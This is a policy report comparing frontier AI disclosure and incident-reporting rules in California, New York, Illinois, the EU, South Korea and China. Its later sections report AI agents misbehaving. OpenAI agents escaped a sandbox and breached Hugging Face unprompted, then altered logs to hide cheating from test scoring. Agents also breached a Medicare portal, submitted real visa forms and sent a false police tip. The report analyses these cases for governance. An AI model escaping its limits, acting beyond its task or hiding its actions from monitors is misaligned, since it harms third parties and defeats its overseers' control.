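Summaries of the RAISE Act disagree because New York replaced the act's text after the governor had signed it. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after securing a promise of amendments, and complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the December text covered companies based on the cost of their computing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists third-party audits and whistleblower protections, both in earlier drafts, among the provisions that negotiators dropped. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026,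 according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The replacement, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as bill S8828, copies most of SB 53 almost word for word. The thresholds, the ten framework topics, the 30-day rule, the contents of the transparency report and the ban on false statements are the same. But a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. This small difference in wording may give an official who thinks a framework is too vague a stronger case in New York.

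New York also creates a permanent office for the subject within its Department of Financial Services. Every two years, large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office, and they must share its costs. The statement names their main owners and contacts but contains nothing about their models. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will know which large developers accept that the law covers them, instead of having to guess from estimates of training compute.

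New York's office can also write regulations, including new reporting or publication duties if it decides they would serve safety and transparency. For example, if it finds the first transparency reports uninformative, it could require more without waiting for the legislature. In California, a new publication duty would need a new statute.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also follows California's text closely and adds a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's publication duties and its own framework, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other,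 and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, the framework and audit duties in Illinois start on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. The clause on transparency reports is in the same section of the statute but has no later start date, so it appears to apply from 1 January 2027. If so, for the first year Illinois will require large developers to summarise assessments they made under a framework that the state does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, because the same companies already need a framework in California.

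| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Coverage | Over 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | The same as California |
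| Framework | Ten topics | The same topics, "in detail" | The same as California |
| Transparency report | Seven basic items, and four summaries from large developers | The same | The same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Supervising body | OES receives reports and the Attorney General sues | Office in the Department of Financial Services, with the Attorney General | Emergency Management Agency, with the Attorney General |

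New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. In all three states, the main penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that published no transparency report would not face them.

Because the texts match closely, one framework and one system card per model can satisfy most of the duties in all three states. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts New York's choice to harmonise with the patchwork of state AI laws some feared. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine consider the three laws a de facto national standard because developers operate nationwide. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market.

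### Are published commitments enough?

Supporters defend this design mainly because it can adapt quickly. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey argues that legislators should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. New York's experience supports this argument. The duties in its law begin more than 18 months after the legislature's June 2025 vote, but a developer that learns of a new danger can rewrite its framework in a week and must publish the result within 30 days.

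Supporters also expect the documents to improve later laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes disclosure as the information infrastructure that future AI policy will need. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly call SB 53 a "critical first step", but treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. Their judgment deserves weight because several of them know the subject closely, though one author now works at Anthropic, another works at OES, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

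Critics argue that the laws make developers state their plans without addressing the dangers. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It scores the Act from 0 to 3 on ten principles. The Act scores 2 ("partial") on security, transparency and cooperation, 1 ("vague") on five principles, including safety and accountability, and 0 ("absent") on data stewardship and explainability. The Act also gives no one the power to forbid a release, requires no audits and creates no dedicated regulator, all of which SB 1047 would have done.

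The scores are based on principles that SB 53's drafters did not set out to meet, and the zero for data stewardship does not reflect AB 2013. The phrase about intentions is also overstated, because a large developer must report the results of its assessments as well as its plans, and must follow its own framework. The criticism is strongest on proof, since nobody outside the company has to confirm that the reported results are right or that the company followed its framework.

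Bailey's argument about speed does not answer that criticism. It is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, since they would soon be out of date, but not to leave the company's own tests unchecked. Illinois has shown that a state can let developers choose their methods and still require an audit.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes, however, that Illinois auditors will test companies against the companies' own standards. A developer could therefore pass easily with a weak framework and fail with an ambitious one. All three laws share this problem, because they penalise companies for breaking their frameworks but not for writing poor ones. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise less. SaferAI found the frameworks weak even when companies had less to lose by promising more. Public criticism of weak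 frameworks encourages developers to promise more, but it did not stop the retreats of 2025.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes to remove that incentive through minimum federal standards for every published framework and independent assurance that developers meet them. Someone would have to keep the standards current, and the difficulty of doing so is why supporters preferred disclosure. An agency could update them faster than a legislature could. New York's office already has some of the necessary power, but its explicit authority to add duties covers reporting and publication rather than the strength of safeguards.

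CSIS compared state bills through June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law. A more demanding bill than SB 53 may well have failed in 2025, leaving California with no statute. But Illinois has since made audits compulsory, a requirement California gave up when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 less than two years earlier.

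## What must developers tell European regulators, and how do South Korea and China differ?

The European Union requires more detailed information from AI developers than any US state does, but most of it goes to a regulator in confidence. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. They apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce the duties a year later. South Korea and China also design their rules more to inform the state than the public, though they require different information.

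### Duties for every general-purpose model

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* gives the developer of any general-purpose model four duties:

- to keep technical documentation up to date, including how the company trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- to give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and to meet their own duties under the Act
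- to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect owners who have reserved their works from data mining
- to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training

Only the training summary has to be public. Developers of open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is among the most powerful. Outsiders can test an open model themselves, which partly justifies the exemption, but they can't learn from the weights which tests the developer ran or what it found.

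The Commission issued a template for the training summary in July 2025. A company must list the main public datasets it used, state whether it also used licensed data, user data or the output of other AI models, and name the websites that supplied the most content, which for a large company means the top 10% of the domains it scraped. This is often enough for a newspaper to learn whether a company scraped its site, but usually not for a novelist to learn whether the company used a particular book.

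The template is vaguer about quantity. For text, a company chooses one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more. AI21 Labs, which stopped disclosing its figure of 1.2 trillion tokens, could comply by choosing the middle range. Still, the summary improves disclosure on a subject that companies have mostly kept quiet about. The European Commission gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

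### The documentation form

The Act does not specify the format of most of these documents. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail. Rishi Bommasani, who worked on both the transparency index and the California Report, was vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's transparency chapter.

That chapter, published as the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), contains a form for the technical documentation. Boxes on the form show who may receive each item, and some items have a precise version for the AI Office and a rougher one for everyone else. The table shows what each recipient could learn about a hypothetical model.

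| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (learned numbers in the model) | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations | About 10²⁵ operations | Nothing |
| Size of training data | 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens | About 2 × 10¹³ tokens | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | The figure in megawatt-hours | The same figure | Nothing |
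| Reasons for the main design choices in training | About 200 words | The same text | Nothing |
| Kinds of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers should give companies that build on the model the information meant for them without being asked, and those companies can expect answers to reasonable further questions within 14 days. The AI Office must request its information, giving a legal basis and a purpose, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its work at the time. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the documentation, but requires them to publish only contact details for requesting it.

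This arrangement stops a rival from learning a model's training compute by becoming a customer. It also means that the AI Office sees the form only if it asks. If a developer doubles the compute for its next model, it records the new figure in a file that the Office may not request for months.

### Documents for the most powerful models

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market through their reach, or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires the developer to:

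- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on it
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack

The Code turns these duties into two main documents, a safety framework for the whole company and a report on each model. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text by one of the vice-chairs, lists what the framework must contain. Much of it resembles California's list, such as risk thresholds and the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them. But a European framework must also estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. This forecast, which SB 53 does not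 require, could warn the regulator of a dangerous ability before any model has it. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model.

In the model report, the company explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable and documents the tests and safeguards behind that judgment. It sends the report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months, so the Code does more than US state law to keep information current after release. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released. If the Office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the public could be using the model for three weeks before any regulator sees the complete assessment.

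Signatories commit to publishing summaries of both documents only "as necessary", meaning when publication would help people assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code lets companies remove sensitive commercial information and does not give the public a right to either document.

| Document | The public | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Training-content summary | In full | In full |
| Copyright policy | A summary, if the company chooses | On request |
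| Technical documentation | Nothing required | On request |
| Safety framework | A summary, where necessary | In full, without a request |
| Model report | A summary, where necessary | In full, without a request |

California requires more public disclosure, as large developers must publish the framework itself and summaries of their risk assessments. A company subject to both laws may therefore have to publish in California what the EU would let it summarise or withhold, and Europeans can read it too. But this doesn't help them with models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, which are below California's threshold.

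The lower European threshold also creates work for the AI Office. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find another way to identify the most advanced models. If the Commission does neither, the Office will receive many reports on models well behind the frontier, and its staff will have less time for the important ones.

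### Who signed the Code, and what signing changes

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported more when the first signatures were announced, but every company it named as a signatory is still on the list.

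xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It has therefore agreed to send model reports to the AI Office, but not to use the Code's methods for documentation and copyright. Meta refused to sign at all, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported. The Commission's list also does not include Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek.

Companies that did not sign the Code have the same legal duties, such as publishing a training summary and keeping technical documentation. A signatory can point to the Code to prove compliance, while a company outside it has to show the Commission that it has used "alternative adequate means". The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi reported that they were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

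However, the Code states that even following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its obligations. This is sensible, because a company could fill in every part of a model report and still have tested the model badly. A non-signatory such as Meta could also, in principle, send the AI Office better evidence than the Code requires, but outsiders would find it hard to judge that evidence because the Act does not require Meta to publish it.

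According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A large company could decline, as Meta did, but it would then have to negotiate its own method of compliance with a regulator that has already endorsed another.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce requests for information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission require a developer to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to judge whether it has complied. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Office can ask the Commission to request information for the panel's work.

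The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model when it cannot establish compliance from the information it has gathered, or when it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may then demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and may appoint outside experts to test it.

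Suppose a company's model report concludes that a model cannot give useful help to someone building a biological weapon, and the panel has reason to doubt it. The AI Office could first discuss the tests with the company's staff, then demand the full results. If doubts remained, the Commission could order the company to let experts run their own tests by a fixed date.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, makes this power much stronger than the Act's wording suggests. Access can extend to the model's weights and the machines that run it, and can include everything the developer's own employees can use. The company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could learn the test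 questions and train its model to pass them.

The regulation also includes rules to keep the experts independent. When choosing one, the Commission must consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the choice. Suitable people may be hard to find, because some of those who know frontier models best gained their experience testing them under contract for the developers. The Commission can still appoint these people if it judges them independent enough, since such ties do not automatically disqualify them.

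The Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market before completing an investigation, if it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. SB 53 gives no California official a comparable power.

The Office intends to start with technical discussions with developers, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If discussions fail, formal requests, evaluations and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover are available. Discussions are quicker than a formal case and may get more information from a cooperative company, but outsiders cannot judge how well they work because the questions and answers are not public. Article 92 does not require the Office to publish the results of an evaluation either, and the Act's confidentiality rules limit what it could release.

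Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the Office if its developer breaks the rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the channel for doing so. These companies may notice missing or wrong documentation before the Office does, because they rely on it for their own products.

### Limits of the European system

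The AI Office needs enough skilled staff to use these powers. In July 2025 the leaders of the safety drafting groups called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They praised its existing staff but found them so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. An office this busy can check that a model report covers every required topic, but will struggle to notice that a company chose an easy test. The group leaders recommended copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but uses higher pay and faster hiring to recruit experts from the leading developers.

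A second limit is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that arise from development, and the Code's signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life. These provisions fit together most easily when a company later releases the model, because its assessment can then cover the period before release. The AI Office has a weaker basis for demanding information about a model that a company keeps for its own research. The unreleased models behind the cyberattacks of summer 2026 therefore raise much the same problem in Europe as in California.

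Amendments in 2026 did not remove either limit. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It gave general-purpose models no extra time and left Articles 53, 55, 91 and 92 and their dates unchanged. It requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but does not set a number of staff.

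The amendments give the Office new powers over some products built on general-purpose models, mainly those where one company makes both the model and the product, such as a chatbot. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, but they could not inspect a laboratory in California. They also have no equivalent right to inspect premises when investigating the underlying model. The amendments removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice for general-purpose models through an implementing act, on the ground that such codes have limited legal effect. The Commission must publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

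### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. China has built its system from several regulations since 2022. The table compares their main requirements with Europe's.

| | European Union | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the main duties | A general-purpose model on the market, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | A system trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that meets further criteria | A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people |
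| What the state receives | Technical documentation, frameworks and model reports | Results of the company's risk management | Assessments of the algorithm and the service's security |
| What the public sees | A training summary, and sometimes summaries of safety documents | Notices and labels showing that AI is in use | A registration number and a short description |
| Official clearance before release | No | No | Yes, in practice |

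For powerful models, Article 32 of South Korea's Act requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative, whose tasks include submitting these results. The ministry can demand documents and send officials to a company's premises if it suspects a violation or receives a complaint.

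The Korean public learns much less about these risks. Companies must tell users in advance when a service relies on generative AI, and label its output. This helps people recognise an artificial image, but not judge whether the model behind it is dangerous. Article 34 requires more for "high-impact" systems, such as those that screen loan applications. Their operators must prepare to explain, as far as is technically possible, the main criteria behind a result and the general nature of the training data. The Act does not require frontier model developers to publish a safety framework or a system card.

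China's system began with its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see in a news feed or shopping app. A company whose service could influence public opinion must register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within 10 working days of starting the service. It must also submit a self-assessment and report later changes. The regulator publishes part of the filing, typically a few paragraphs on how the algorithm works and what the company uses it for. The company must display its registration number.

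In 2023 China added rules for generative AI offered to the public. Services that could influence opinion need a security assessment and an algorithm filing, and in practice a company must complete registration before launching such a service publicly. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, companies were to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and show that at least 90% of the model's answers were acceptable. During an inspection, companies must also explain the source, size and type of their training data, how people labelled it, and how the algorithm works.

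The state therefore learns a great deal about a Chinese chatbot before its release, including some information that American developers refuse to publish. Very little of this reaches the public. The regulator's list of registered generative services, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024, gives basic details such as the service's name, company and registration number. It omits the test results, so readers can tell that a chatbot passed but not how narrowly or on which questions.

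Chinese regulators also want the information for a different purpose. The first group of risks in the 2024 standard concerns content that violates "core socialist values", including material that the government considers a threat to its authority. A model that refuses political questions could pass such an assessment and still be able to help someone carry out a cyberattack. The generative AI rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so registration doesn't give the regulator regular information about a developer's internal models.

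## What must developers report between releases?

The documents released with a model leave out most of how a developer uses its models internally, and any later accidents. SB 53 requires separate reports on both, which go to a state office in confidence. The law defines a reportable accident very narrowly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into another company's servers, and a state official told legislators that OpenAI did not have to report it.

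### California's confidential summaries

Large frontier developers must send OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless a developer tells OES in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The Act does not define a reasonable schedule or expressly let OES reject one.

A company that made no risk assessment in a quarter has nothing to summarise. It must follow its own safety framework, but it decides how often the framework requires it to assess internal risks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that tying reports to risk assessments gives companies a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous, unless the law also sets minimum requirements.

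The Act does not list what a summary must contain either. Charnock and colleagues find a similar gap in Europe, where the Code of Practice calls for developers to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but does not specify which facts to include. New York's law will require confidential quarterly summaries too.

Only OES staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The statute (text at AGORA) lets OES pass accident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. If a summary described an internal model with alarming hacking abilities, OES would have no express authority under the Act to alert a federal agency. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information that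 matters to national security.

### What a fuller report would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures for internal models that would apply to any model doing "privileged" work, such as AI research, producing training data, running evaluations or maintaining the company's core systems. A company would still have to make these disclosures if it also released the model to the public. The table lists all 15 disclosures and marks the four that the researchers would prioritize.

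| Subject | What the developer would disclose | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to its public ones | |
| Capabilities | Their scores on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research | |
| Capabilities | Their share of the computing it spends on running models internally | |
| Capabilities | Where their abilities differ from those of public models, such as a leap in hacking | Yes |
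| Usage | The kinds of task they do | |
| Usage | Whether they run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering | |
| Usage | The share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews, and how | Yes |
| Safeguards | The monitoring, limits and human approvals in place | Yes |
| Safeguards | How it has tried to defeat its own safeguards | |
| Safeguards | Scores on tests of misalignment and of how well people can monitor the models | |
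| Governance | Which internal uses it prohibits | |
| Governance | Its rules for staff, and the channels for reporting incidents | |
| Governance | Which worrying behaviours it monitors, and its planned responses | Yes |
| Governance | How it reviews and updates these practices | |
| Governance | Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are | |

If outsiders know that an internal model is a variant of a public one, they can infer what safety training it probably received. The share of computing matters because a model can often do more with more computing, so its training compute alone may understate its abilities. The number of people with access helps outsiders judge whether an insider could misuse the model.

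Charnock and colleagues chose the four priorities because they offer a large benefit with little burden or risk to the company. As a result, the list leaves out the share of computing and the length of unsupervised runs, which are among the best indicators of how far a developer has automated its own research. It also leaves out attempts to defeat the safeguards, so a company could truthfully report that it monitors its internal models without revealing that the monitoring had never been seriously tested.

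The researchers prefer a separate periodic report to a new section in the system card, because much internal use, such as everyday research, isn't tied to a particular release. If little has changed since the last report, the company could mostly reaffirm that report, but it should still report any new kind of privileged work, even if it thinks the overall risk is the same.

They also acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. They did not estimate how much money or staff time the reports would require. Some of the suggested tests are hard to run reliably, and the best models may soon score too high for the results to be informative. A company that has to publish its findings may examine itself less closely, or may use a competitor's weaker practices to justify its own. Most importantly, outsiders without access to the models and the systems around them would struggle to confirm that a report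 is accurate.

Charnock and colleagues nonetheless think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a false statement would stay on record and could later embarrass them. That seems optimistic, because developers hold almost all the evidence that could expose a false statement about their internal models.

### Which accidents must a developer report?

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any one of four events:

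- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

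Every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold, must report these events. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The EU's Code of Practice has its own categories of serious incident, with deadlines that vary by category.

| Rule | Event | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | OES |
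| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the company learns that its model was involved | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
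| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days, counted the same way | The same |
| Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days, counted the same way | The same |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, counted the same way | The same |

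The Code's deadlines are shortest for events that could spread, such as a power failure or a cyberattack, and longer for a single death, where an early report is less likely to prevent further harm. The Code also requires a signatory to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days after that. California allows, but does not require, a developer to amend its first report if it learns more.

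The Californian report can be very short. The form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also submit reports, but OES is only required to review those from developers.

California's chapter protecting employees who report wrongdoing defines "critical safety incident" more broadly. According to the text at FindLaw, the chapter covers theft of model weights that results only in property damage or loss. It also applies to general-purpose models below the computing threshold. A model theft that did a company millions of dollars of damage without hurting anyone could therefore be a critical safety incident under the employee chapter but not under the first part of the definition for developers.

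### The breach of Hugging Face

The first major test of the definition came just over six months after the law took effect. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could attack software. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the agents to an isolated environment. Without being told to, the agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

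OpenAI's technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, found that the agents ran their code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

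If the breach was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it to OES. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an OES deputy director, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The first three parts of the definition support that conclusion:

- **Model weights.** This part requires death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt.
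- **Catastrophic risk.** The agents did one of the things the Act lists, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the harm was nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control.** OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but this part also requires death or bodily injury.

The fourth part does not require injury, so the disagreement is about deception. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to complete their task. The evidence of deception became stronger on 26 August, when an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that agents had altered records of their own actions to hide cheating from the software that scored the test. Altering records to hide misconduct is deception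 in the ordinary sense of the word, although one could argue that this software was part of the test and not one of OpenAI's controls.

Commentators also disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, also say the law covers only behaviour outside an evaluation, and conclude that the breach triggered no mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena point out that the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, did not plan for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the behaviour in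 question is deceiving the developer, which a hacking test is not designed to elicit.

The last condition is that the incident shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this would be the hardest to meet, because the financial harm was limited, nobody was injured, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk. However, the breach showed that agents would attack a real company without instructions, which a high score on a hacking test does not show. The Act does not define "materially" or specify what to compare the risk with, so it is reasonable to argue either that the incident meets this condition or that it does not.

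Arnold and Llerena therefore call the answer "far from clear", though the August findings, which came out after they wrote, have strengthened the case for a report. Snow gave OES's view 16 days before those findings came out, but in September an OES spokesperson still defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

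A better definition would not depend on such fine judgments. As Arnold and Llerena argue, an office often needs a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer or whether the risk has increased, so it makes little sense to require proof of both before a report is due. A broader duty would also help ensure that "severe or high-risk events are tracked and addressed in a timely ...", which was the purpose the California Assembly's analysis of the bill gave for incident reports.

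The breach also exposed an ambiguity in SB 53, which does not define "internal use." The agents at Hugging Face were being tested by OpenAI rather than doing research for it. A company might argue that such tests are not "use" and leave them out of its quarterly summaries. Charnock and colleagues' proposal has a similar gap, since it covers models that run evaluations but does not clearly cover models that undergo them.

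OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI. The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, so a signatory does not have to wait for an injury or prove that a model was deceptive before reporting one. But GovAI adds that the European rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with each other.

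### Accidents that developers discover late

Every deadline in the table except New York's clearly starts when the developer discovers an incident or its model's part in it, and that discovery can take months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

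Effects that small would not meet the three parts of SB 53's definition that require serious harm. Even if the fourth part applied, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell California, not Australia. It also does not require a developer to notify the organisation its model has harmed, although that organisation may urgently need to change its passwords or check what the agent copied.

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. Most were from May or June, so the public learned of some of them several months after they happened. The cases are still valuable, because few would have become public under the reporting laws. But the total includes only cases that OpenAI found and chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, or whether they do so more often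 than those of a company that has published nothing.

Anthropic has had similar delays. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October.

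Anthropic reported the false tip fairly soon after finding it, so most of the delay was in detection. A 15-day deadline that begins at discovery would not have shortened that delay. It also gives a company with poor monitoring more time than a careful one, because the 15 days start later. To judge a company's performance, a regulator needs to know when an incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it reported it. Of these dates, SB 53 requires the form to ask only for the first. OES will know when it receives a report, but it can't tell whether the company met the deadline unless it also asks for the date of discovery.

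### Broader definitions and near misses

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance that covers much more than SB 53. Under the guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator put in place, even if no outsider is harmed. Cases where an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving don't count, because the agencies want to separate attacks on a model from failures of the model itself.

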